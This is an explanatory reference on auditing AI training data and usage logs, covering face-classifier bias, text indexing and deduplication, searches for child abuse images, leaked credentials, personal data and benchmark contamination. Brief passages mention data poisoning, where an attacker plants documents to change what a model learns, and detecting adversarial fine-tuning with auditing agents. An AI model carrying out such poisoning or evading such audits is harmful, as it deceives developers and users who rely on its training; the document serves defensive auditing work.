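# Auditing training data and usage logs: what fixed records show about an AI system, and what needs a running model

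## What does it mean to audit a dataset rather than a running model?

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the material that went into it, against a stated expectation. Regulators, companies, journalists and academic researchers use audits to look for errors that affect one group of people more than another, private or illegal material in training data, false claims by a developer, and dangerous behaviour. What they can find depends heavily on what the developer or operator provides. This may be a fixed record, which is stored material such as a training set or a log of past use, or a running model, which is a trained system that auditors can give inputs to and observe. A dataset audit examines the data used to train or test a model without running the model. A log audit examines stored records of what a system received and did.

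Definitions of "audit" vary in strictness. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) requires a specific, named target, stated expectations, and assessors who are operationally separate from the team that built the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit more loosely, as a systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers the companies with the most capable systems. It calls for third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. None of these definitions requires the auditor to run a model. Birhane and colleagues sorted 341 academic papers on auditing and classed data audits separately from audits of products, models and algorithms, because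 the methods tend to differ.

### A study that did both

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined software that labels photographed faces as male or female. They began with two existing benchmarks, which are standard collections of test examples: IJB-A, a US government set covering 500 public figures, and Adience, in which they could label 2,194 people. One of the researchers assigned each person a skin type on the six-point scale that dermatologists use. People with lighter skin (the first three types) made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

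This part of the work needed no face-analysis software. It established what the benchmarks contained, and simple arithmetic then gives an idea of how many errors a classifier could make on one group and still score well overall. In IJB-A, 4.4% is 22 women. On a test with one photograph of each person, a classifier could misclassify seven of them and lose only 1.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. The count could not show whether any product on the market did misclassify them.

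Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They ran commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on it in April and May 2017. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% (Microsoft), 34.5% (Face++) and 34.7% (IBM). No system's error rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

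Those figures describe how three products performed that spring on one set of portraits. They do not explain the gap. The skewed benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience, can't be assumed to have caused the errors, because they were test sets and the vendors' descriptions of their products did not mention what training data they had used. Buolamwini and Gebru were able to weaken one other explanation, that some parliaments supplied worse photographs. They repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, where pose and lighting were most consistent, and the error rates for darker-skinned women still ran from 23.8% to 36.0%. They suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were scarce in the vendors' training data, but they did not have the records needed to check this.

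### The dividing test

An auditor who reads these results might wonder whether glasses affect the error rate. If the auditor had access to the commercial systems, they could photograph one person with and without glasses, submit both pictures and receive two new labels. With IJB-A alone, they could only count the people wearing glasses in the existing photographs.

In this reference, the difference between a running model and a fixed record is that an auditor who thinks of a new question can give the model a new input and get a response. A fixed record can't produce that response, however large it is and however cleverly the auditor searches it.

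The outputs of a running model become a fixed record as soon as the session ends. Like IJB-A, a spreadsheet of the labels that Microsoft's system returned in 2017 can't be used to answer the question about the glasses. The same is true of a transcript, the full log of one run of a chatbot or an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks). A transcript contains the inputs, tool calls, outputs and any recorded reasoning. It may run to thousands of lines, but it covers only one course of events.

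Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which evaluate past behaviour, from prospective audits, which take place before release or try out situations that have not yet arisen. This distinction only partly matches the one between auditing a dataset and auditing a running model. Fixed records suit retrospective work, but an auditor can also examine a training set before the model's release, and can query a running model long after the incident that prompted the audit.

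### How a model is made, and what each stage leaves behind

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set during training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually collect and clean data, train a general "base model" on it, refine that model, combine it with other software into a product, release the product and then keep updating it.

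In pretraining, the model works through a very large, mostly web-derived collection of text and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. For a passage of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$ and weights $\theta$, training adjusts $\theta$ to make

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

as small as possible, which amounts to giving high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Many developers then use preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers people or other models preferred, to train the model's manner of answering.

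In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *Controllable AI* (2026) gives the objective as $\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$, where $R$ is the score and $x$ is an output drawn from the model. A developer can hand an auditor a pretraining collection, which exists before training starts, but the text that a model learns from in reinforcement learning does not exist until the model writes it. A developer who saves only the prompts and the scoring rule therefore has no record of the answers the model was trained on.

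| Stage | What goes on | Records it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict a huge body of text | The text, filtering code, training logs, saved copies of the weights |
| Fine-tuning | The model learns from example requests and answers | The examples |
| Preference training | The model learns from comparisons between answers | The competing answers and the choice between them |
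| Reinforcement learning | The model learns from scores on its own outputs | Prompts, scoring rules, and the outputs if the developer kept them |
| Testing | Developers or outsiders measure the model | Test questions, outputs, scores |
| Use | People and other software interact with the product | Chat logs, records of automated decisions, agent transcripts, complaints |

Some developers publish nearly all of this, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material and then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model could handle. Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning used separate datasets. The institute released the data, the code, the training logs and intermediate copies of the weights, known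 as checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a more recent release that includes training code, data mixtures and checkpoints from every major training stage.

Even with this much openness, an auditor has to check which record they are examining. Ettinger and colleagues separate the "pool" of about 9 trillion cleaned tokens from the "mix" of about 6 trillion that they prepared for pretraining, and a mix may repeat some documents. An auditor who searches the pool may therefore find a text that the model was never trained on, and one who counts each document once may underestimate how often the model was trained on a repeated text.

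According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, openness on this scale is unusual among the most advanced models, and the public knows little about how they are developed. Birhane and colleagues observed that, as a result of such secrecy, many data audits study openly available datasets and try to generalise from them to industry practice.

Usage logs describe a whole product rather than the model alone, which complicates an audit. A chatbot may include a separate filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, so a refusal in a chat log may have come from the filter. Developers also keep adjusting their models after release, so a log from March may describe a system that is effectively different from the one the auditor queries in September.

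### Borderline cases

Stored weights count here as access to a running model, even though they are a file that sits unchanged on a disk. Anyone with suitable hardware and code can load them and give them new inputs, so Cen and Alur treat possession of the weights as including the ability to query the model. Training data and training code together don't count as such access. An auditor with enough computing power could use them to train a model, but it would be a different model and may not behave like the one under audit. This is because of underspecification, which means that the same data can yield many models that fit it equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

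An auditor can use an AI to read a dataset. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 inspect the data used to fine-tune versions of OpenAI's GPT models. Inspecting the data this way is still a dataset audit, because Claude is the auditor's tool, much like a search program, and the GPT model doesn't need to run. In most of their set-ups Claude could also query the fine-tuned model, and an audit that includes such queries is no longer an audit of data alone.

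The position changes when the auditor examines data with the audited model's own weights. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use the phrase "training-data auditing" for finding out whether particular texts were in a training set that the auditor cannot see. Their method cuts a document into chunks and feeds each chunk to the target model. One of the scores it computes is perplexity,

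$$\exp\Big\{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big\},$$

which is low when the model gives the text high probability. Models often predict a text better if they trained on it, so low perplexity counts as evidence of membership. The method combines the chunk scores into a document score and compares it with the scores of similar documents known to be absent from training, which lets the auditor control how often the test accuses a document wrongly.

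By the test above, this procedure is work with a running model, although its name suggests a dataset audit. The auditor does not have the dataset. The model writes no text, but it computes new probabilities for passages the auditor has just chosen, and the scores cannot be produced without it.

### Kinds of access

Cen and Alur divide what an auditor may receive into four categories:

- the training data;
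- the training procedure, such as the objective and the rules for selecting a model;
- the model "skeleton", which is the architecture and the connections between components, without the weights;
- the trained model, at levels that range from sending queries, through seeing output probabilities and fine-tuning, to holding the weights.

Unlike a trained model, a dataset can't respond to a new input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of the system an auditor can see. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and internal activity, and allows fine-tuning. The paper also introduces "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how developers built and deployed the system,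 such as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test findings. In this scheme, only outside-the-box access permits an evaluation of data, so an auditor with full access to a model's weights may still be unable to examine its training data.

Writers use these labels inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access. Niu and colleagues call their setting black-box although it supplies the probability of each token, a level of access that Casper and colleagues would class as grey-box. In this reference, black-box access means inputs and outputs only, white-box access adds the weights and internal activity, and neither term covers training data.

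Logs fit awkwardly into the older lists. Cen and Alur have no category for them among their four, which they say are not exhaustive. They give observing a hiring algorithm's ratings of job applicants as an example of black-box access. That is right if the auditor picks the applicants, but if the employer hands over last year's ratings, the auditor is doing a log audit. Brundage and colleagues make the distinction more clearly, listing system logs and evaluation results under "system information", separate from "system access". How much access is enough is still disputed, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) extends the debate to the number of queries and the computing power an auditor gets.

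### Five kinds of question

The rest of this reference groups the questions auditors ask about this material into five kinds. The face-classification study includes an example of each.

1. What is in the record? How many of the people in IJB-A, for instance, are darker-skinned women.
2. What happened? Which label IBM's system returned in spring 2017 for the portrait of a particular Senegalese member of parliament.
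3. How will the system behave? Whether it will do as badly, or worse, on snapshots taken in poor light, which nobody has yet submitted.
4. Why did it behave so? The errors might come from scarce training examples, from the threshold the vendor chose for calling a face female, from cameras that expose lighter skin better, or from several of these at once.
5. What would have happened otherwise? What IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women would have been if the company had trained the same system on a balanced set of faces.

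## What can be established by searching a training set?

Counting the darker-skinned women in IJB-A answered a question of the first kind, about what is in the record, and one researcher could label every person in that benchmark by eye. Training collections are too large for this. CommonPool, a public dataset of images and captions from the web, has 12.8 billion entries, and looking at one per second without a break would take about 400 years. Auditors therefore search such collections by computer, read a small part of them, or do both. Any of these methods can show that something is present, but showing that it is absent is much harder because auditors miss some of what they are looking for with every method.

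### Searching for text

The simplest question is whether a particular string of characters appears in a collection, and how often. The usual approach is to build an index first, because reading tens of terabytes from beginning to end for each string is slow, and an auditor may have thousands of strings to check.

One kind of index is a suffix array, which lists every ending of the text in alphabetical order. For "banana", the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The endings that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list. The number of these endings, two, is the number of times "ana" occurs. About fifty halvings are enough for a text of $10^{15}$ characters.

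A full suffix array takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more compact design called an FM-index. It keeps only every 32nd position in the suffix array, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the program can work out the missing positions. The index is 44% of the size of the text. Indexing 46 terabytes took 50 days on one machine, and counting a string of up to ten characters then took less than half a second.

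If an exact search finds a string, the training set contains it. But the search will miss a passage that is spelled differently, interrupted by a stray line break or translated, and the auditor has to know what to search for.

Counting tools help with that last problem. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran the same counts on ten collections without looking for any particular text. They found, for instance, that ten question marks in a row occur about 9 million times in C4, a widely used web collection. They also looked for duplicates by computing a hash for each document, which is a short code that a fixed formula produces from the document's contents. Identical documents have identical hashes, so the program only had to compare the codes. About half of the documents in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en were duplicates, as were over 60% of those in The Pile, whose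 makers had repeated some sources on purpose. Each "document" in LAION-2B-en is an image caption, so duplicates there may belong to different pictures.

Hashes of this kind change completely if one character changes. To find documents that are nearly the same, programmers often use a technique called MinHash. The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of documents $A$ and $B$ is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

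$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Next, the program assigns every run a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is $J$. Repeating this with a hundred different numberings gives each document a summary of a hundred numbers. Comparing every pair of summaries would still take too long, so the program splits each summary into, for example, 20 groups of five and compares two documents only if all five numbers agree in at least one group. The chance of this is

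$$1-(1-J^5)^{20},$$

which is over 99.9% for documents with a similarity of 0.8, about 47% at 0.5 and about 5% at 0.3. A paraphrase shares few five-word runs with the original and will usually escape.

### Fingerprints, patterns, classifiers and clusters

In most countries, an auditor may not lawfully collect or view images of child sexual abuse, even to search for them in a dataset. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images they have already identified, and an auditor can compare these with the hashes of images in the dataset without opening any picture. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, matches only an identical file. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the image, so it catches more copies. The auditor must choose how similar two perceptual hashes have to be to count as a match, and a looser threshold flags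 more innocent pictures. Neither kind of hash can reveal an image that nobody has reported before.

Pattern scanners search for text in a known format. A payment card number has a certain length, for example, and many of the secret keys that programs use to log in to online services begin with fixed characters. Scanners often raise false alarms, because random digits can match a format, and they miss anything whose format is not on their list. GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, blocks users from publishing keys of recognised types unless they override the block. According to Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), 51.8% of the working credentials in a training collection of public code from GitHub had a format that the default block does not recognise. GitHub omits some of these formats deliberately. A Google key for displaying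 maps, which developers are supposed to put in web pages, starts with the same characters as a key to Google's paid AI models, so a scanner can't distinguish them by pattern.

A classifier is a model trained to sort items into categories, such as "explicit" and "not explicit". Unlike a hash list, it can flag material that is new. Its weakness is arithmetic. If a share $p$ of the items is bad, the classifier's detection rate is $d$ and its false positive rate is $f$, then the share of its flags that are correct is

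$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a collection of a billion documents contains 1,000 bad ones. A classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 950 of them, along with about 10 million good documents. Classifiers are therefore mostly useful for choosing which documents to examine by other means.

Clustering is useful when auditors don't yet know what they are looking for. A model converts each item into a list of numbers, so that items with similar content get similar lists, and a program groups the items whose lists are most alike. The auditor then reads a few items from each group. This gives a quick picture of the main kinds of material in a collection, but a few unusual documents may be placed in a large, ordinary group and go unread. The same lists also allow a nearest-neighbour search, which starts from one known bad item and retrieves the items most like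 it.

### Reading a random sample

An auditor can also pick documents at random and have people or an AI model read them. This needs no index or hash list, and readers can notice problems that nobody had thought to search for.

If a share $p$ of the documents is bad, the chance that $n$ random draws all miss them is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose readers find no bad documents in a random sample of 3,000. If 0.1% of the collection were bad, the chance of this result would be $0.999^{3000}$, or just under 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is $3/n$ when a sample contains no bad documents.

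| Documents read, none bad | Upper limit on prevalence (95% confidence) | Bad documents that could remain in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | about 0.0001% | 1,000 |

A clean sample of 3,000 documents is good evidence that a collection isn't full of illegal or private material, but an auditor can learn almost nothing from it about rare items. If a billion documents include ten bad ones, the auditor would have to read about 26% of the collection for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against poisoning, in which an attacker plants a small number of documents to change what a model learns.

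These figures also hold only if readers recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise only half, the limit after 3,000 clean readings doubles to 0.2%. Auditors can measure the share that readers recognise by mixing known bad documents into the sample. Auditors also have to draw the sample at random from the whole collection. Pages from one website are often next to each other in a file, so 3,000 consecutive documents may all come from a few sites.

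### Why finding the item can be enough

An auditor who finds certain kinds of material in a dataset does not need to ask what a model learned from them. An abuse image is another copy in circulation, and everyone who downloads the dataset makes one more. A working password lets anyone who reads the dataset log in. Both are true even if nobody trains a model on the data, or if tests show that a trained model never reproduces the image or password.

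Where the presence of material in a training set is itself a harm, it may also be illegal, depending on the country and the kind of material. For other findings, such as copyrighted songs or leaked test questions, further evidence is needed to show that anyone did something wrong or that a particular score is unreliable.

### Child abuse images

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), working at the Stanford Internet Observatory. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel described the steps:

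1. LAION had run its own classifier on the images and recorded how likely each was to be unsafe. Thiel's team took the entries with the highest scores and sent the links to PhotoDNA.
2. The team passed matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully look at the images and discard false positives.
3. Starting from the confirmed images, the team ran a nearest-neighbour search. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which went through PhotoDNA as well.
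4. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, looked for images that were on no list, and the Canadian centre received the top results.
5. The team compared the exact hashes stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers did not view the abuse images themselves. They examined more than 32 million entries, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. They found 3,226 suspected instances, as 404 Media reported, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them.

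The team started with the entries most likely to be illegal, so the 32 million were not a random sample. The result therefore can't be scaled up to the whole dataset, which would give an unsupported figure of more than 180,000 images. But 1,008 is probably too low. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so developers who downloaded the images earlier may have trained on material that the auditors could no longer reach. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

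LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, as the study was coming out. LAION (2024) then checked it against 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and against a further list from Thiel. The check could include images whose links no longer worked, because researchers had computed hashes for the whole dataset in early 2023. LAION removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries in August 2024.

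LAION described 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to suspected material known to its partners, which is true only of exact copies. The two organisations' lists together produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links came from Thiel's list alone. Matching exact hashes against even a very large list can evidently miss a good deal, and no hash list covers images its compilers have not seen.

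If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone could have found them by comparing the old and new versions of the dataset. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries that its classifier and keyword filters had flagged, so that the illegal links are hidden among them. Just after the report appeared, Thiel said he knew of no platform that had taken down a model trained on the data.

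In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, the charity that had checked Thiel's matches, examined a much smaller dataset called NudeNet, which has more than 700,000 images and is used by researchers to build nudity detectors. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. The charity used image matching and manual review, and did not look for abuse material that was new to it. The dataset had been available on the website Academic Torrents since June 2019, and the identified images disappeared from the site after the charity sent a removal notice.

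The two cases show how much the choice of method depends on prevalence. The charity counted roughly one such image per thousand in NudeNet, so a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. For the same chance of including one of the 1,008 validated images in LAION-5B, an auditor would have needed a random sample of about 17 million.

Companies now run such searches on their own data before training. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, says that Amazon compared training data from outside sources with hashes of known abuse images and removed the matches before training any model. It also says that NCMEC received more than 1 million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and that most came from Amazon.

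Amazon said it had set its threshold so loosely that a high percentage of the matches were false positives, so the number of reports can't be taken as the number of abuse images. Investigators could do little with the reports because Amazon supplied almost no information about where the files had come from, and NCMEC told the company that the reports were impossible to act on. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that people had mistaken the surge in reports for a surge in AI-generated images. All 380,000 of Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025 were hash matches to known material, and none concerned AI-generated images.

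### Working passwords and keys

*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, June 2026) describes what is probably the largest search of this kind. The security company Truffle Security downloaded every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets and models, a total of 187 million files in about 815,000 dataset repositories. Its scanner searched for strings that matched the patterns of passwords or keys, then tried each one on the service that had issued it. The company found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

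Testing whether the keys still work removes nearly all the false alarms that pattern scanners usually produce. The test needs the live service behind each key, but no running AI model. Truffle Security sells the scanner and so has an interest in showing that leaks are common, but a key that still opens an account is strong evidence of a leak. The total is best read as a minimum, because the scan finished without errors on only about 670,000 of the repositories and a pattern scanner can't detect keys of an unfamiliar type.

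Less than 1% of the repositories contained a working credential, but these included some of the best-known collections. People also build datasets by copying from existing ones, and about 44% of the credentials appeared in more than one dataset. In one case, somebody pasted a key for the service Infura into a conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation ended up in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and from there the key spread to 1,131 datasets.

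Deleting a key from one dataset therefore does little good, because the owner or the provider has to cancel it. Ayrey reported that the company had warned Hugging Face and the owners of the most dangerous keys before publication, and was asking providers to cancel the rest in bulk. Past experience suggests that many will keep working. When Truffle Security examined The Stack v3, a collection of code from 224 million GitHub repositories, it found 543,699 credentials that still worked in July 2026, half of which had been public for more than two years.

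### Personal data

For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, an audit of CommonPool, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries, and ran software that reads the text inside pictures. To find résumés, they searched that text for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". This gave 3,770 hits, of which they could download 3,634. They looked at these and discarded any that were illegible, plainly fake or not résumés, which left 805. Finally, they looked for each person online and accepted 168 résumés as real, requiring at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year, to match a public profile or news story.

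Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole dataset. Because the sample was random, the count of 168 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{168} \approx 13$, so an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues gave a wider interval, 136,000 to 200,000, because they made several estimates and wanted to be confident in all of them together. They presented 136,000 as a minimum because the interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for résumés that the keywords missed or real people with no public profile.

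Much of this work was needed because the automatic tools were unreliable. Presidio, Microsoft's program for detecting personal information, flagged names in 1.3 million captions and financial account numbers in about 1,800, but many of the flags were false, and some of the flagged text was random digits. The researchers counted only what they had checked by eye. They confirmed pictures of credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and Social Security numbers. One photograph showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

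To protect people, CommonPool's makers ran a face detector on the images and had the download program blur the faces it found. Hong and colleagues tested this by running Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random entries and checking the faces that the original detector had missed. They estimated that the program leaves a face unblurred in at least 100 million images in the full dataset. The dataset's documentation describes the blurring, but the researchers had to compare that description with the data to get this figure.

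Like LAION-5B, CommonPool is a list of links, so its contents shrink as links break. All the links worked in March 2023, but 21.4% of those in the sample failed in April 2025. A company that downloaded the dataset early may hold images that an auditor can no longer see.

The legal effect of finding someone's résumé in a training set depends on the jurisdiction. Under the European Union's data protection law, information about an identifiable person is personal data even if anyone can find it on the web, so anyone subject to the law who processes a dataset containing it has legal duties. The privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt much "publicly available" information. CommonPool's host offers a tool that lets people remove their own data, but they first have to know that they are in the dataset. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded CommonPool's family of datasets about 2.2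 million times.

### Copyrighted works and missing licences

A search sometimes turns up a copyrighted work that nobody was looking for. Elazar and colleagues listed the longest document in each collection and found that it was the same in The Pile and RedPajama, the *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences*, at 28 million tokens.

Authors and musicians often want to know whether their work is in a dataset. The Atlantic has built public search tools for this. In June 2026 it added four music databases, according to Engadget's *Investigation by The Atlantic reveals many millions of songs*. One has 12 million tracks, another has 9 million, and two have about 100,000 each. They include hits by Taylor Swift and Bad Bunny. The same track may be in more than one database, so adding the four figures could overcount the songs.

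A match in such a tool shows that somebody included the song in a collection, but not which companies used the song. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reproduces The Atlantic's warning, issued with an earlier tool for YouTube videos, that a company may have left out some of the videos when it developed its products. Evidence from inside a company can come closer to showing use. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* draws on data from a hacker who broke into Suno, including source code that shows how the company collected millions of songs and lyrics. Even then, copying a song breaches copyright only if the copier had no permission and no legal exception applies, and courts rather than auditors decide that.

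Permission is hard to establish from a dataset's own labels. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources and compared the licences there with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the licence categories they did give were wrong more than half the time. Longpre and colleagues published the corrected records with a tool for filtering datasets by licence. A correct label can also mislead. CommonPool's licence allows commercial use, but Hong and colleagues point out that it covers the table of links and captions, not the photographs.

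### Leaked test questions and wrong labels

A benchmark for a language model is supposed to contain questions that the model has not seen before. If the questions and answers were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Xu and colleagues used their index to look for the questions of 24 benchmarks in two pretraining collections and three recent crawls of the web. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, moving along one word at a time, and calculated the share of strings that appear somewhere in the collection:

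$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings found at least once}}{\text{number of strings checked}}$$

They called an item "clean" if $\eta$ was below 20%, "dirty" if it was 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between. A question with 40 such strings, 34 of which occur in the collection, has an $\eta$ of 85%, so it counts as dirty.

Twelve of the 24 benchmarks had more than trivial contamination. The highest rate was about 40%, in SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. For tests of this type, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage that the model has to read. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so finding them on the web is expected and doesn't mean that the questions leaked. The evidence is stronger for question-and-answer benchmarks, where they found most of the leaked questions together with the correct answer.

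The method would also miss a translated or reworded question, counting it as clean although a model could learn the answer from it just as well. Xu and colleagues now run a public bulletin that tracks contamination as new web crawls appear. A dirty item in a web crawl makes a score suspect only if the developer trained on that part of the crawl, and measuring how much the item raised the score requires running the model.

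Test sets also contain errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) studied ten widely used test sets. They trained models to predict the labels, picked out items where a model confidently predicted a different label from the official one, and asked paid reviewers to judge them. The reviewers found the official label wrong in about half of the cases they reviewed, which implied that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs. The true rates may be higher, because reviewers did not check items where the model's prediction matched the label, and both can be wrong.

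Reading a sample avoids that blind spot. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models. They estimated that about 6.5% of the questions had errors, such as a wrong official answer or no correct option, and published the corrected set.

An auditor can use these error rates to interpret a system's scores without running the system. If 6% of a test's labels are wrong, a system that answers every item correctly will score 94%, so one that scores 97% must have matched some of the wrong labels.

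## How far does training data predict what a model will do, and can behaviour be traced back to it?

An auditor who finds skewed photographs or a leaked password in a training set can rarely tell from the data alone what the trained model will do as a result. Cen and Alur argue that it is often impossible to establish a system's behaviour from its training data, because the data leaves the model underspecified. The developer also chooses an architecture, a learning algorithm and settings such as how far the weights move at each step, and these choices can change the model's accuracy, its fairness and its performance on unfamiliar inputs.

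They raise the same objection to audits of the training procedure or the architecture alone. Only access to the trained model avoids the problem, because the auditor then examines the particular model that people will use. They think reading the data can still help auditors decide where to look for harm. But they expect strict rules about the contents of training data to achieve little, since a model trained on compliant data can still behave badly.

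### A cow on a beach

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 500 photographs of cows in fields and 500 of camels on sand. Let $s$ be 1 if a photograph shows the shape of a cow and 0 if it doesn't, and let $g$ be 1 if it shows grass. Every cow photograph has $s = g = 1$ and every camel photograph has $s = g = 0$. The model computes

$$\text{score} = a s + b g$$

and answers "cow" if the score is above 0.5. Training adjusts the weights $a$ and $b$ to bring the score as close as possible to 1 for cows and 0 for camels. Any pair of weights with $a + b = 1$ does this perfectly.

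A cow on a beach has $s = 1$ and $g = 0$, so its score is $a$. A model with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$ relies mostly on shape and classifies the cow correctly, while one with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ relies mostly on grass and classifies it as a camel.

In this example the starting weights, which developers normally pick at random, decide which model the developer gets. The usual training method, gradient descent, moves each weight a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error. Since $s$ and $g$ are equal in every photograph, each step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Training that starts from $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$ ends at 0.8 and 0.2. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones.

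An auditor with the photographs can see that every cow stands on grass and report a risk. To find out which rule the model learned, someone has to test it on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The auditor can also look for training examples on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. If the training set included even one cow on sand, a perfect fit would require $a = 1$ and therefore $b = 0$.

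*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a commercial image recogniser identified cows in alpine pastures but did badly with cows on beaches. *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) measured how much chance alone can matter. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only random details such as the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. On pairs in which the subject and object had changed places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

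Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a similar ambiguity into a much larger language model, GLM-4.5-Air. The model had to choose which ship to send on a trading run. One copy first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples of the same kind, in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. When the researchers tested cases where the two motives conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time, a difference nobody could have predicted from the 8,192 examples.

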